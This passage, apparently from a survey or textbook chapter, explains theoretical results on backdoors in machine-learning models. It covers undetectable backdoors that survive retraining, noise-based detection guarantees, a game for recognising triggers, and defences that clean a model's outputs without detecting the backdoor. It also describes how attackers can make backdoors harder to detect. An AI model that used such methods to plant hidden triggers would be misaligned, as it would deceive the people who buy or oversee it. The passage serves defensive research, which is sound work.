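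Further training won't necessarily remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that any network has an equivalent version of similar size that gradient descent leaves unchanged. But a buyer who retrained such a network would see that its weights hadn't changed, which would itself be suspicious.

The results for random features don't directly cover ordinary deep networks, where training changes every layer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call these results a proof of concept. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) claims a similar guarantee for pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, assuming that sparse principal component analysis is hard.

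### Guarantees against small triggers

Some detectors come with a guarantee for triggers that change a picture only slightly. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, NeurIPS 2023) presents one. It adds random noise to a clean picture from each class and records how often the suspect model gives each label. It averages these shares over the pictures and takes the largest average. A high value is suspicious because it means noise pushes many kinds of picture into one class. The defender trains clean models and uses them to set the alarm threshold and a limit on false alarms.

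The guarantee depends on three quantities. Let Δ be the length of the change that the trigger makes to a picture, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and π the probability that a triggered picture still gets the target label after the noise. If Δ is small, noisy copies of the clean picture overlap with noisy copies of the triggered one, so some of them must get the target label too. Their share is at least Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(π) − Δ/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If s is the alarm threshold, detection is certain when

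Δ < σ · [Φ<sup>−1</sup>(π) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(s)].

With σ = 0.5, π = 0.95 and s = 0.4, the right-hand side is about 0.95. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, turning a 4 × 4 square from black to white is a change of length 4, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, though the detector may still find such a trigger. The buyer doesn't know Δ or π for her suspect model, so a pass only rules out backdoors whose triggers are both small and resistant to noise.

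Noise can also protect a model in use. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of each input stops small changes to the input from having a large effect, even if the model is malicious. The averaged model is still accurate if the correct answers vary smoothly from one input to the next. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change, and enough noise to stop that change might make the model useless.

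Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out another gap in this protection. They imagine a tax authority that uses a model to decide which returns to audit. One backdoor lets any customer of the attacker escape an audit by spelling an address a particular way. Another always exempts people on a secret list. Averaging the model's output over noisy copies of a return could stop the first, because most copies would lose the special spelling. It doesn't stop the second if the model also gives the wrong answer for every input close to a listed person's return.

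### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An inspector may be unable to find a trigger in advance and still recognise it when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game between an attacker and a defender, who must judge a particular input:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f, which labels every input 0 or 1. The function must come from a class that the defender knows.
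2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class. It must give x* a different label from f but agree with f on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The trigger must be drawn at random. An attacker who chose it could prepare two functions that look equally ordinary and differ at that input, and the defender could not tell which was the original. Drawing it at random makes the game easier for the defender than a real purchase, in which the attacker designs the trigger.

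The best defender with unlimited computing time has a chance of losing proportional to d · ε, up to the 50% she would get by guessing. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of labels.

The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a replacement function from them, and uses it to predict the label of the input in question. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains no inputs whose labels the attacker changed. She repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function. For a VC dimension of 10 and an ε of one in 100,000, each sample can contain about 20,000 inputs, and the error rate is provably at most about 0.15% if she repeats the procedure enough times.

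This defence works better the rarer the backdoor is, because the defender's samples are then less likely to include a changed input. Detectors that look for a backdoor's side effects tend to work worse as the backdoor gets rarer. But this defence's requirements become impractical for neural networks. If the VC dimension is ten million, the same error rate requires an ε of one in 100 billion and samples of 20 billion inputs.

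Christiano and colleagues prove that, when computing time is limited, any class an efficient algorithm can learn from random examples also has an efficient defence. They also construct classes that are easy to defend but hard to learn, so the reverse isn't true. Decision trees show how a defence can work without learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until the input reaches a leaf, which gives the label. The defence flags any input that reaches its leaf only after unusually many tests.

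Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. The chance that a random input reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep is at most 1,000/2<sup>30</sup>, or about one in a million. If the backdoored tree differs from the original at the trigger, it also differs on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. For these inputs to make up no more than 1/2<sup>60</sup> of the total, the depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 60. The original tree's leaf is almost certainly less than 30 deep, so the backdoored tree's leaf must be more than 30 deep, and the defender flags the trigger. She needs no clean data and evaluates the tree only once.

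Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for all Boolean circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can imitate these circuits, so no efficient defence works for all neural networks either. Both results assume that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. An efficient defence might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces. It is an open question whether one exists even for very shallow circuits.

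### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues present a defence that treats every model as if it had a backdoor, which they compare to washing one's hands without first finding germs. The defence runs the model only on random inputs, never on the suspicious input itself, and combines the outputs.

As a simplified example, suppose the correct answer is always twice the input, and a backdoored model follows this rule except at 10, where it returns 0 instead of 20. The defender splits 10 at random into two parts, such as 3.7 and 6.3, and adds the model's answers, 7.4 and 12.6, to get 20. If the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs and each part on its own looks like an ordinary input, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. The defender can repeat this with new random splits and take the median of the sums, which is very likely to be correct, without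 learning whether the model has a backdoor.

The method needs only the model's answers and assumes nothing about how the supplier trained the model, so it can work even against an undetectable backdoor. All of its assumptions are about the true labels. One version repairs the answer to one input at a time and works when the labels nearly follow a linear or polynomial rule. A second version produces a complete clean model and works for certain yes-or-no rules, including those that depend on only a few features and those that a shallow decision tree can express.

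Both versions guarantee accuracy on average, but not the correct label for every input. They also guarantee that the answer is essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. They are worthwhile only if they take less work than training a new model.

The pixels of a photograph don't determine its label by a simple rule of this kind, so the theorems don't cover the image classifiers a buyer might want to clean. They better fit some scoring tasks with a few numerical inputs, but a buyer can often train her own model for those tasks. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work for real models.

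This defence also makes nearly the opposite assumption to the game of Christiano and colleagues, in which the attacker chooses the data distribution and the trigger is random. The defence assumes that the distribution is natural and that the attacker chooses the input. This is closer to an ordinary purchase, because a supplier can choose the trigger but usually can't choose what road signs look like.

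### Worst cases and ordinary attackers

Several detectors find nearly all BadNets models. This is consistent with the proofs, which show only that some backdoors are undetectable. The proofs assume a more capable attacker than one who follows a published method, but a supplier with a strong reason to cheat might be that capable.

Ordinary benchmarks tend to make backdoors look easier to detect than a real attacker's would be. Yan and colleagues point out that the benchmarks' default training settings suit someone who wants an effective backdoor quickly. A real attacker trains the model once and needs the backdoor to work only often enough to be useful, so they can give up some speed and reliability for stealth.

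The theorems also differ in how much of the training the attacker controls. Pichler and colleagues' attacker changes only the data, and the attacker who hides a backdoor in random features needs to control only the random numbers. A real supplier often controls both and may also choose the training recipe. That choice can make detection harder, because a backdoored model from one recipe may resemble a clean model from another. A buyer who fixes the recipe in advance narrows the range of models an honest supplier could deliver, but this helps only if she can check that the supplier followed the recipe.
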